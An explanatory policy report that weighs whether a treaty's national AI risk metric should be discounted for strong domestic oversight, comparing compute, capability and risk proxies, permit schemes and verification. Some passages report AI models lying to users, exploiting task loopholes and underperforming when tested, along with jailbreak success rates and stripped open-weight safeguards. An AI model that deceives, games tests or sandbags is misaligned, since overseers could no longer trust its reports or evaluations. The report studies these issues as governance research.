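# Should strong domestic oversight lower a country's measured contribution to AI risk?

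## What a national AI risk metric measures and what an adjustment would change

A national AI risk metric measures how much one country's artificial intelligence adds to dangers that other countries share. An international agreement could use it to give heavier duties to states that add more risk. The open question is whether a state should get a lower score because its regulator is strict and its AI companies are careful.

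The dangers are large-scale. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) names cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the acquisition of biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. It adds that these risks could stem largely from a few decisions by frontier companies (the makers of the most capable general-purpose systems), such as whether to start a big training run or release a model. These companies work in only a handful of countries, but the harm need not stay there, because malicious software crosses borders in seconds and a pathogen in days. If all countries had equal duties, a country with no frontier developer would have the same duties as one with several, and inspectors would spend much of their time in countries with little frontier development.

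An agreement could impose several kinds of duties. It might cap a state's compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It might provide for inspections of data centres and laboratories, with more frequent visits where the number is high. It might bill each state for a share of the inspectors' costs, or of a fund for accident victims. A modest agreement might only require governments to report large training runs, test results and incidents. For a cap, it matters only whether a state's number is above or below a threshold, while in a shared bill each state's number affects what every other state pays.

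### Compute, capability and risk

Nobody can directly measure a country's contribution to AI risk, so negotiators would have to choose a measurable proxy. Koessler and colleagues compare three candidates: compute, capability and risk itself. They write about single models and about thresholds, the preset values above which a company or regulator demands extra safety measures. They do not apply the comparison to whole countries, but most of it carries over.

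Compute is the easiest to count, but Koessler and colleagues call it "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives two reasons why compute is an imperfect proxy. First, more training compute lowers a model's prediction errors fairly smoothly, but its practical abilities don't improve as smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from the American company OpenAI, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, while later ones, trained with about 2 × 10²² operations, suddenly did far better than chance. Second, better algorithms keep increasing what a given amount of compute can achieve. The article cites estimates that these improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, after three years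 a training run of fixed size would achieve what took sixteen times the compute at the start, so a treaty that specified a fixed number of operations would quickly become outdated.

Compute is even harder to count for a country than for a model. No agreed standard defines what "training compute" includes. Most estimates cover only the final run of basic training, while the EU's AI Act also counts later refinements and the production of artificial training data. Running a popular system over its lifetime can take far more compute than training it. It can also be unclear which country the compute belongs to. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,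 Bessent says*. A treaty body would have to decide whether to count those chips towards the country that hosts the data centre or the country whose engineers use them. Any adjustment for domestic oversight would make that decision matter more, since the two countries may have very different regulators.

Capability, meaning what a system can actually do, is a closer measure of danger than compute. A model that can break into computer networks on its own is worrying however little compute went into it. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest capability thresholds as a key trigger for extra safety measures. But they define risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and the likelihood depends on much besides the model's abilities. A model that sits behind strong security and refuses dangerous requests poses less danger than an equally capable one that anyone can download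 and strip of its safeguards. Capability is also hard to total for a country, because ten mediocre systems do not amount to one brilliant one. A national capability metric would probably have to use the level of the country's best one or two systems.

Measuring risk directly would settle the matter if anyone could do it well, and other industries try. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable. An AI equivalent might limit how much a model may raise the odds that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Koessler and colleagues think such limits are, in theory, the ideal basis for deciding when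 precautions are necessary. But they find AI risk estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for any decision, and they warn that binding thresholds may create an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

### The adjusted metric

A safety discount is an attempt to get nearer to risk without estimating risk outright. It starts from a count of compute or capability and then corrects for how carefully a country handles what it has. Ministers at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul already spoke of risks that would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", a phrase that only makes sense if mitigations can bring the danger down. The discount puts a figure on how far:

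adjusted metric = Q × (1 − d × S)

Q is the base quantity, the unadjusted measure of a state's AI activity, such as its frontier training compute. S is the safety score, which rates the state's precautions from 0 to 1. The maximum discount, d, is the share of Q that a perfect score removes. The adjustment multiplies Q by the safety factor, 1 − d × S. If d is 0, the safety score has no effect. If d is 1, a state with a perfect score counts as contributing no risk, however many data centres it runs, which is hard to believe of any country. The example below uses a d of 0.5, so a perfect score halves the state's measured contribution.

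The score S combines domestic oversight and developer practice. Domestic oversight covers a state's AI safety laws and its staff, powers and record for enforcing them. Developer practice covers companies' testing, security, monitoring, incident reporting, and decisions to delay or stop. One can be strong while the other is weak. A government may pass strict rules that its companies evade, or have hardly any rules while a cautious company voluntarily holds back a product. They can also change at different speeds. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced what *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the first living example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order on entering office, which ended the rule at once but left laboratories free to continue testing as before.

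Now take three states, with d at 0.5. The numbers are invented and stand for no real country.

| State | Compute (Q) | Safety score (S) | Safety factor | Adjusted metric | Share of raw total | Share of adjusted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 36 | 60% | 49.7% |
| B | 30 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 27 | 30% | 37.2% |
| C | 10 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 10% | 13.1% |

State A has twice B's compute, but after the adjustment its figure is only a third larger.

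How much A gains from its discount depends on the duty tied to the metric. Suppose the agreement splits a bill of $100 million for inspections in proportion to the metric. On raw compute, A pays $60 million, B $30 million and C $10 million. On the adjusted figures, A pays $49.7 million, B $37.2 million and C $13.1 million. B and C pay more than before, despite their own small discounts, because A's discount is larger. Or suppose the agreement caps every state at 40 units. A's 60 raw units would exceed the cap, but the discount lowers its total to 36 and lets it keep building until it has about 66.7 units of real compute (40 ÷ 0.6).

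All of this assumes that the score is about right. The *assessed factor* is the multiplier that the scorers assign, and the *true factor* is the fraction of risk per unit of compute that remains after a state's precautions. A's assessed factor is 0.6. If its precautions remove only a tenth of the risk, its true factor is 0.9, and the metric gives 36 when the figure should be 54. Leaving the score out can also cause error, because counting raw compute sets every state's factor at 1. If A's precautions work as well as the scorers think, the raw figure of 60 overstates the danger by two-thirds.

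### Where things stand in late 2026

Recent compute thresholds apply to models and their makers, not to countries. The EU's AI Act, for instance, classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and places extra duties on the company that provides it. The 2026 talks between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have produced promises to communicate. The AI terms that the two governments published in September don't tie any duty to compute, capability or a safety score.

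Those terms came out of Trump's summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan a few days earlier, and that chip export controls were kept out of the discussion. The talks therefore did not cover the hardware that a compute-based treaty would have to count. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical apart from Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence". The texts set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

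Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American broadcaster, that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. On his account, even a hotline depends on domestic oversight, because the two governments could agree on a threshold for telling each other about incidents only after those systems were in place.

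For the November China–US AI dialogue, Bessent spoke of exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A Chinese commentary, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"), laid out a more ambitious agenda of common categories and grades of AI risk, and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report them. It argued that later coordination is impossible without a shared definition of "major risk". A national risk metric would also need that definition.

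Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no details of what they would be or when negotiations would begin.

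The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue takes the stage") that the next session of the separate, formal dialogue would be on the 27th of the month. It is unconfirmed whether officials met that day or what, if anything, they agreed, and English-language news outlets seem not to have followed up.

A treaty with caps and inspections looks a long way off. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, and VOA reported that Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The dispute over a discount is about how to design an agreement that the two leading powers have not begun to draft. Few people have written about this exact question, so the three positions described here are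 drawn partly from arguments about related ones. The first is to grant the discount and count A as 36, on the grounds that its precautions make each unit of its compute less dangerous. The second is to count only raw quantities and leave A at 60, because nobody can score safety well enough to subtract it. The third also leaves A at 60, but sets a pass-or-fail minimum standard of oversight and rewards states that meet it with lighter inspection.

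## The case for a discount

Two arguments favour a discount. The accuracy argument is that two countries with the same compute do not pose the same risk if one guards it better. The incentive argument is that a government or company that gains nothing from precautions will take too few.

### Equal compute, unequal safeguards

Counting every unit of compute the same means assuming that safeguards make no difference, and government tests suggest that they make quite a lot of difference. A raw count is therefore not neutral, though it can look that way because negotiators have it before anyone judges safety.

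The nearest thing to a like-for-like comparison is *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had similar overall capabilities to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and similar hacking abilities to Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic. Its safeguards were weaker in places. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the US models that CAISI tested. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software.

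The gap was wider in an earlier test. In 2025 NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, tried a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording requests to get around a model's safety rules) on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and on US reference models. The most secure DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

Both tests come from a US agency judging Chinese products, and Beijing would want a different examiner before accepting a score based on them. But not all of CAISI's results were unfavorable. None of the publicly known attacks for hijacking AI agents worked on GLM-5.2. A bigger limitation is that CAISI compared the models' capabilities, not the compute that went into them, so its findings support adjusting a capability metric more directly than a compute metric. GLM-5.2 also answered fewer sensitive biology questions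 than the other Chinese models in the test. Companies under the same government can evidently differ a good deal, which makes a single score for a whole country hard to justify.

Safeguards can also change quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, the later of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. The time needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A treaty body that scored countries every few years would therefore be using outdated scores. The institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so no country has yet earned a perfect score.

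The score can be quite inaccurate and still bring the figure closer to the truth than the raw count. State A's figure is 60 before the discount and 36 after it, because the scorers believe its precautions remove 40% of the risk. If the precautions actually remove more than 20%, the correct figure is below 48, the midpoint, and therefore closer to the adjusted figure than to the raw one. In general, the discount reduces the error as long as a country's precautions achieve more than half of what the scorers credit them with. A negotiator who thinks it worse to understate a danger than to overstate it would want a higher threshold than half.

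### Why companies and states underinvest

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, describes a market failure. Much of the harm from an AI system falls on people who neither made nor bought it, so the company that made it doesn't bear all the harm it causes. Taking precautions, such as delaying a release for more testing, may also lose the company customers to a less careful rival. Governments face a similar choice, particularly when they believe other countries aren't taking comparable measures.

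Tsoy (2026) models one version of the problem in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. A single company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. Making the language model safer benefits all the businesses, but the supplier recovers only part of that benefit when it bargains over fees. It may therefore spend less on safety than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. Tsoy considers everyday errors, such as bad legal advice, and excludes catastrophes. The gap is presumably wider for catastrophes, because a foreign victim of a cyberattack pays the supplier no fee. However, Tsoy's analysis supports the claim that suppliers underinvest in safety more than it supports a discount as the remedy, since a compulsory minimum safety level also raises investment in the model.

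The trade-off in taking precautions is easiest to see in compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that a chip working on safety research is neither serving customers nor helping to build a stronger model. Gan's starting scenario gives 50% of a company's compute to research on stronger models, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. In the model, moving more of the customers' share to safety, especially early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, but customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would otherwise have received over 18 months. The probabilities are assumptions fed into the model, not forecasts. The scenario still illustrates the difficulty, because the company and its customers bear the losses while everyone shares the lower risk.

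A treaty based on raw compute would not change this, because State A would count as 60 whether it had a thousand inspectors or none. A discount would offset some of the burden of its precautions.

### Christoph's risk-weighted permits

The proposal closest to a safety discount comes from Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (February 2026), he proposes a permit system modelled on the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005. He writes that emissions covered by that market have fallen by roughly 47% since then, although it began badly, with too many permits and a price crash. He thinks compute is an even better unit to regulate than carbon, because cloud companies already meter and bill it by the hour.

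A regulator would first decide which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and signs of capability. It would then cap the total compute available for those runs over a set period, and developers would obtain permits denominated in units of compute. Independent evaluators would examine each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse. Their findings would feed into a risk multiplier, which raises or lowers the number of permits the developer needs for each unit of compute. Developers could trade permits. The regulator would enforce the rules with random audits and escalating penalties, aiming to make compliance cheaper than cheating.

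Christoph gives no permit price and no values for the multiplier, so these numbers are invented. Two developers each hold 100 permits and plan a run of 100 units. The careful one has a multiplier of 0.7 and needs 70 permits, while the careless one has a multiplier of 1.3 and needs 130. If the careless developer buys the careful one's 30 spare permits at $1 million each, it pays its rival $30 million because it lacks the same safeguards.

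Unlike the safety factor in the adjusted metric, which can only fall below 1, Christoph's multiplier can also rise above 1, so it can penalise carelessness as well as reward care. It also loosens the cap as developers improve. If both developers earned a multiplier of 0.7, their 200 permits would cover about 286 units of real compute. Christoph doesn't say whether the regulator should then issue fewer permits. If the regulator didn't, better safeguards would lead to more frontier training, and part of the safety gain would be lost.

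In this scheme the multiplier applies to developers, and countries have only a minor role. Revenue from permit auctions could pay for auditors in places that lack them, and groups of countries could agree to accept one another's audits. Christoph's wider research concerns incentives "across jurisdictions", according to the World Economic Forum's *Joel Christoph* profile, but a national version of the scheme would need several additions.

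A national version would need a rule for combining developers into one figure. Suppose State A has two companies, one with 45 units of compute and a multiplier of 0.5, the other with 15 units and a multiplier of 0.9. Together they count as 36 units, the same as applying a factor of 0.6 to all 60. Under that calculation, the government gets no credit for its laws or inspectors, except where they have changed what the companies do. Giving it such credit would require someone outside the government to grade it. A national version would also need penalties that work on states. A regulator can fine a company or revoke its permits, but an international body usually has to rely on other governments to punish a state that cheats. Finally, the reward has to reach whoever pays for the precautions. Under Christoph's proposal, developers save money directly. If a treaty cuts a government's inspection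 bill instead, the companies that delayed their products gain nothing unless the government passes the saving on.

Other permit schemes share some of these features but lack the safety multiplier. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which countries agree to cap their total production of compute and robots, and sell the permits to the highest bidder. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) want a permit market to reward efficiency, so that AI uses less energy and smaller organisations can afford it. A safety discount for countries would roughly combine Larsen and colleagues' national cap with Christoph's multiplier.

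### Mehta's Effective Compute-at-Risk

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, published in July, adjusts compute differently. The proposal concerns models that AI companies use internally, before or instead of releasing them. Its measure of how much damage a misbehaving model could do is called Effective Compute-at-Risk:

Effective Compute-at-Risk = compute × autonomy × reach

Compute is the model's effective training compute. Autonomy runs from 0 to 1 and compares the model's freedom to act with that of the most independent system in the industry. A model scores high if it can use many tools, work on long tasks and connect widely to networks. Reach, also from 0 to 1, is the share of users and other computer systems that the model could affect, relative to the most widely deployed model.

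In an appendix, Mehta scores an invented "Model X", trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It gets 0.70 for autonomy because it has many tools and a lasting memory but can't deploy code on its own. It gets 0.15 for reach because only about 400 researchers use it, although it also feeds code into systems that the company's products depend on. Multiplying the compute by both scores gives 3.15 × 10²⁵, about a tenth of the original figure.

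The regulator would not use that figure. The company has disclosed only part of what the model can do with its tools, so the assessors give ranges as well as best guesses, with 0.55 to 0.85 for autonomy and 0.10 to 0.25 for reach. Mehta takes the top of each range, so a company scores worse when it discloses less. The result is about 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the model above an illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest controls. Reach matters more than autonomy here. If the company disclosed enough to settle autonomy at 0.70, but reach could still be as high as 0.25, the figure would be 5.25 × 10²⁵ and the model would remain in the top tier.

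Both of Mehta's factors measure exposure, and neither directly measures safeguards, meaning how well the company has tested the model or how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests. Mehta scores testing and robustness separately. A company can still lower its exposure scores by running the model in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) or removing some of its tools. If countries used a total of these figures as their base quantity, a law requiring companies to isolate their most powerful models would therefore lower a country's total, but a law requiring more tests would not.

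Mehta's metric therefore supports a safety discount less than it first appears to, though it does show that equal amounts of compute can pose very different levels of danger. Two of its ideas could also be used in a discount. One is to score secretive countries at the pessimistic end of the range. The other is to set a minimum above zero for the reach of a highly capable model, because a company can connect a sandboxed model to other systems very quickly.

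### How big the reward would be

The adjusted metric makes the incentive easy to calculate. If a state raises its safety score by 0.1, its measured contribution falls by Q × d × 0.1. With d at 0.5, that is 3 units for State A, 1.5 for State B and 0.5 for State C. Multiply by what each unit of duty costs and the result is the reward:

the reform pays if Q × d × 0.1 × cost per unit > cost of the reform

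Suppose each unit costs a state $1 million a year in treaty fees, and a 0.1 improvement requires a team of inspectors who also cost $1 million a year. State A saves $3 million and comes out $2 million ahead. State B comes out $500,000 ahead. State C loses $500,000, so it has no financial reason to improve. Even raising its score from 0.1 to a perfect 1 would save State C only $4.5 million a year.

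The reward for improvement depends heavily on the type of duty. The table shows the reward when one state improves by 0.1 and the other two stay the same, under a fixed fee, the shared $100 million inspection bill, and the cap of 40 adjusted units from the earlier example.

| State | Units removed | Saving at $1 million per unit | Saving on a shared $100 million bill | Extra compute allowed at a cap of 40 |
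|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | $3 million | $2.2 million | 6.1 units |
| B | 1.5 | $1.5 million | $1.3 million | None needed |
| C | 0.5 | $0.5 million | $0.6 million | None needed |

When states share the bill, a discount saves State A less than simple multiplication suggests. The inspectors still need $100 million, so lowering A's measured contribution raises the price per unit, and A still has the most units.

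None of these savings is large enough to change a frontier developer's release schedule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company won't hold one back for months so that its government can save $3 million. Fees on this scale might still pay for a better regulator.

A cap creates a much stronger incentive. If State A raises its score from 0.8 to 0.9, it can have about 72.7 units of real compute under the cap instead of 66.7. It could devote the whole increase, roughly 8% of its new total, to safety work and still have as much compute as before for everything else. Only 5% goes to safety research in Gan's starting scenario, so an incentive of this size could support a substantial change. B and C would gain nothing, because they are already below the cap.

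Under both kinds of fee, the reward is also largest for the state with the most compute. Supporters can reasonably say that this targets the right states. The United States produced 64.5% of notable AI models in 2024 and China 24.2%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a treaty that changed conduct in those two countries would cover most frontier development. But states with little compute would have little reason to act before developers arrived. If a company moved its data centres to State C to escape stricter rules elsewhere, C's compute would rise, and its reward for regulating would rise too, but only once the company was already operating there.

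The imbalance depends on the kind of reform a state needs. A law or a team of inspectors costs roughly the same whether it covers ten units of compute or sixty, which favours the large state. Setting aside a share of compute for safety research costs A six times as much as C, but A's reward per 0.1 is also six times as large, so a fixed fee gives both states the same return on what they spend.

### What the case depends on

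The discount needs a score that stays reliable when companies and governments have a financial stake in it, though the halfway test shows that it doesn't have to be exact. Current tests often fail to predict how models behave in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and models in experiments have sometimes performed worse when tested than in other settings. Developers also know far more about their systems than any outside examiner. Mehta's penalty for secrecy would encourage disclosure, but an assessor couldn't use it to determine whether a safeguard works.

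To justify a discount, safeguards have to work outside the laboratory, and evidence that they do remains limited, partly because companies and governments record too few incidents. Open-weight models are a particular problem. CAISI warns that users who run such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks, so a country could get credit for protections that any competent user can remove.

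The reward also has to change what someone does. A discount makes compute count for less in careful countries, which works much like a subsidy. In the economic model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably increase safety when those developers are only slightly more careful than their competitors. Subsidized compute can also go into more powerful systems, which may take more effort to make safe. Governments have offered this kind of reward before. A short-lived US rule gave higher chip caps to governments aligned with Washington, and bank capital rules let banks with safer assets hold less capital. Under the discount, State A would receive 24 units of credit on the first day for precautions it already takes. It would have a reason to behave differently only if it could gain more credit or lose what it has.

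## The case for counting compute or capability alone

A rival government can count State A's chips, but it can't easily judge whether A's regulators are any good, and it has reason to doubt A's own account of them. Opponents of a discount for strong oversight would therefore base a country's duties only on quantities that outsiders can check, and ignore its precautions. A more radical argument is that there is no effective oversight to score yet, because nobody knows how to make the most advanced systems safe.

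### What outsiders can check

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes six features that make training compute useful to regulators, including that it roughly tracks risk, since bigger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. It is also easy to calculate, and developers can't reduce it much without weakening the model. Because compute also tracks cost, a high threshold doesn't affect small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing cost about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for 10²⁶.

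The other two features matter most for agreements between governments. Developers can estimate their compute before training starts, so governments could use a treaty to stop a dangerous run before the model is finished. Outsiders, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can also verify the total compute without seeing the model's design or training data.

An inspector who knows how many chips a developer has, and how long they ran, can calculate an upper limit on the computation it used for training. For example, Nvidia's A100, an older chip, performs at most 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a week would take about 53,000 A100s running at full speed.

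Capability is much harder to check than compute. Examiners can test a model only once it exists, and failing to find a dangerous ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. A company could choose easy tests or train the model to underperform on them. Foreign examiners would probably need access to the model itself. A treaty based on capability alone would avoid scoring regulators, but it would still depend on judgements that are open to dispute.

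Even compute can be checked only if governments cooperate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that inspectors could account for compute less intrusively than for electricity or algorithms. But in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart write that many of the ideal technical tools don't exist yet, though they think physical inspections of data centres can often fill the gap. For now, a raw count that rivals would trust probably requires letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

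### What has weakened compute since 2024

Training compute has become a less reliable guide to danger since Heim and Koessler wrote. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute (the compute used in the large initial stage of training) as an example of how a regulatory proxy can go wrong.

The effect of better algorithms is hard to predict. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that they cut the cost of running open-weight models, at a fixed score on a difficult science test, by a factor of about 3.2 a year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 6.8. Over three years, the cost would fall by a factor of less than 4 at the low end and more than 300 at the high end. If a treaty body lowered its compute limit on a fixed schedule, the limit could be far too strict or far too lax.

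Better algorithms would make a cap outdated, and they could also make countries' shares of a bill wrong by helping some countries more than others. The same paper cites an estimate that training became 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with a factor of 2,700 coming from changes whose benefit depends on scale and only about 2.6 from changes that help equally at any scale. If that pattern holds, the biggest developers gain most from new ideas, and State A's 60 units may be worth more than twice as much as State B's 30.

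Developers also improve models after pre-training. Heim and Koessler proposed leaving these later stages out of the count, partly because they usually added only about 1% to the compute. One increasingly important stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that this stage used 3.75% as much compute as pre-training for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model. That is still a small share, but compute understates what the later stages achieve. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

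The most serious problem with counting only training compute is that it leaves out the compute a model uses while it answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in this running compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is well below the EU threshold, but with 10,000 times the usual running compute it would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷, since four tenfold increases at 0.7 each equal 2.8 tenfold increases in pre-training. In practice, many techniques stop helping long before that point, although Ord notes that developers are quickly finding ways past these limits.

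Regulators could add the compute used to run a model to the threshold, but then whether a model counted as dangerous would depend on how someone was using it. A national metric, unlike a threshold for individual models, can avoid this problem by counting all the large clusters of chips in a country, whatever they are used for. But it would then count a chip used to answer customers' emails the same as one used to train a frontier model. Inspectors would also have more places to visit, because developers can spread running compute across many sites more easily than training compute.

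### Two treaties with the same limits for everyone

The more radical argument for ignoring oversight, which doesn't depend on measurement, comes from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align advanced AI with human values. A model's behaviour comes from hundreds of billions of numbers adjusted during training, not from instructions engineers write line by line. Nobody can reliably work out from those numbers why a model did something or what it would do in a new situation. Current models still lie to users and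 exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent this.

Scher and colleagues don't discuss safety discounts, but their argument implies that a discount would change nothing for superintelligence. If no precaution works against it, every state's safety score for that danger is zero, and the adjusted metric equals the raw one. The one precaution they trust is to not train the system at all, and a state that takes it already has a lower raw count.

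The argument is much weaker for other dangers. Training a model to refuse to help build a cyberweapon is easier than controlling a superintelligence, and tests already show large differences between models. Experts also disagree about how hard alignment will be. Even if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a treaty aimed mainly at misuse could still include these differences between models in a country's score.

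Miotti (2023) proposed a similar ban two years earlier in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Both drafts limit individual training runs, not a country's total compute.

| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁴ operations |
| Ban on further training of existing models above | 10²³ operations | No separate limit |
| Training allowed under supervision | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | 10²¹ to 10²⁴ operations |
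| Main supervisors | US and Chinese inspectors, with an international body | National regulators |
| Higher limit for well-regulated states | None | None |

Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, anyone planning a supervised run would first open the code and data to review. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴. Exceptions are possible for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, but they depend on the activity, not on how well the country regulates it.

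Miotti's treaty relies more on governments. States would report where their large concentrations of chips are and negotiate terms for independent evaluators to visit. In the supervised range, developers could train only if they showed that they follow safeguards such as information security and outside audits. States could impose stricter rules of their own, but neither those rules nor exceeding the required safeguards would raise the limit. The ban could be lifted only if a future international agency obtained "compelling evidence" that the most advanced systems could be built and deployed safely.

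Neither treaty relies on counting alone. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given capability about sevenfold. To stop similar advances from weakening the limit, they would also restrict research into better algorithms. Enforcing that would involve whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with researchers. Chips can also be hard to count. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, but that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

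*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an earlier version of Scher and colleagues' agreement. It would fund its inspectorate through payments from states, on a scale derived from the one the United Nations uses for its members' contributions. A state's payment would depend on neither its compute nor its precautions.

### How a discount loosens a cap

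Suppose a treaty caps every state at 60 adjusted units. State A has an assessed factor of 0.6, so it may run 100 units of real compute (60 ÷ 0.6). If its true factor is also 0.6, those 100 units carry the same risk as 60 units without precautions, and the cap holds. If the precautions work less well and the true factor is 0.8, the risk is 80, a third over the cap. In general:

risk at the cap = cap × (true factor ÷ assessed factor)

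| True factor | Real compute allowed | Risk | Compared with the cap of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 17% under |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | Equal |
| 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 33% over |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 67% over |

This volume effect is the best argument for raw counts. Under a raw cap of 60, A's risk would be 48 if its true factor were 0.8. Under a discount, a score that overstates A's precautions lets A build more compute, which adds risk. Even with a perfectly accurate discount, A can use its whole safety gain to expand. Its precautions would reduce the risk from 60 raw units to 36, but the discount lets A build until the risk is back at 60.

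A score can therefore pass the halfway test for improving the metric and still be too inaccurate for a cap. If A's precautions remove 25% of the risk instead of the assessed 40%, the score passes, but A's 100 units carry a risk of 75, a quarter over the cap of 60.

The calculation assumes that risk rises in proportion to compute and that A's precautions work as well at 100 units as at 60. Both assumptions may be too favorable to A. The scorers would have graded safeguards on A's existing systems, but A might use the additional 40 units to train a stronger model that those safeguards can't contain.

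Chips also outlast policies. A new government could close A's safety regulator within weeks and keep all 100 units. A secret training run on those units would take 40% less time than on 60. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this kind of danger for two rivals that have agreed to pause frontier development. As compute grows during the pause, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In one example, the agreement remains workable only through month 18.9. Gan's model has no safety discount, but a discount that let countries accumulate chips faster would presumably shorten that period.

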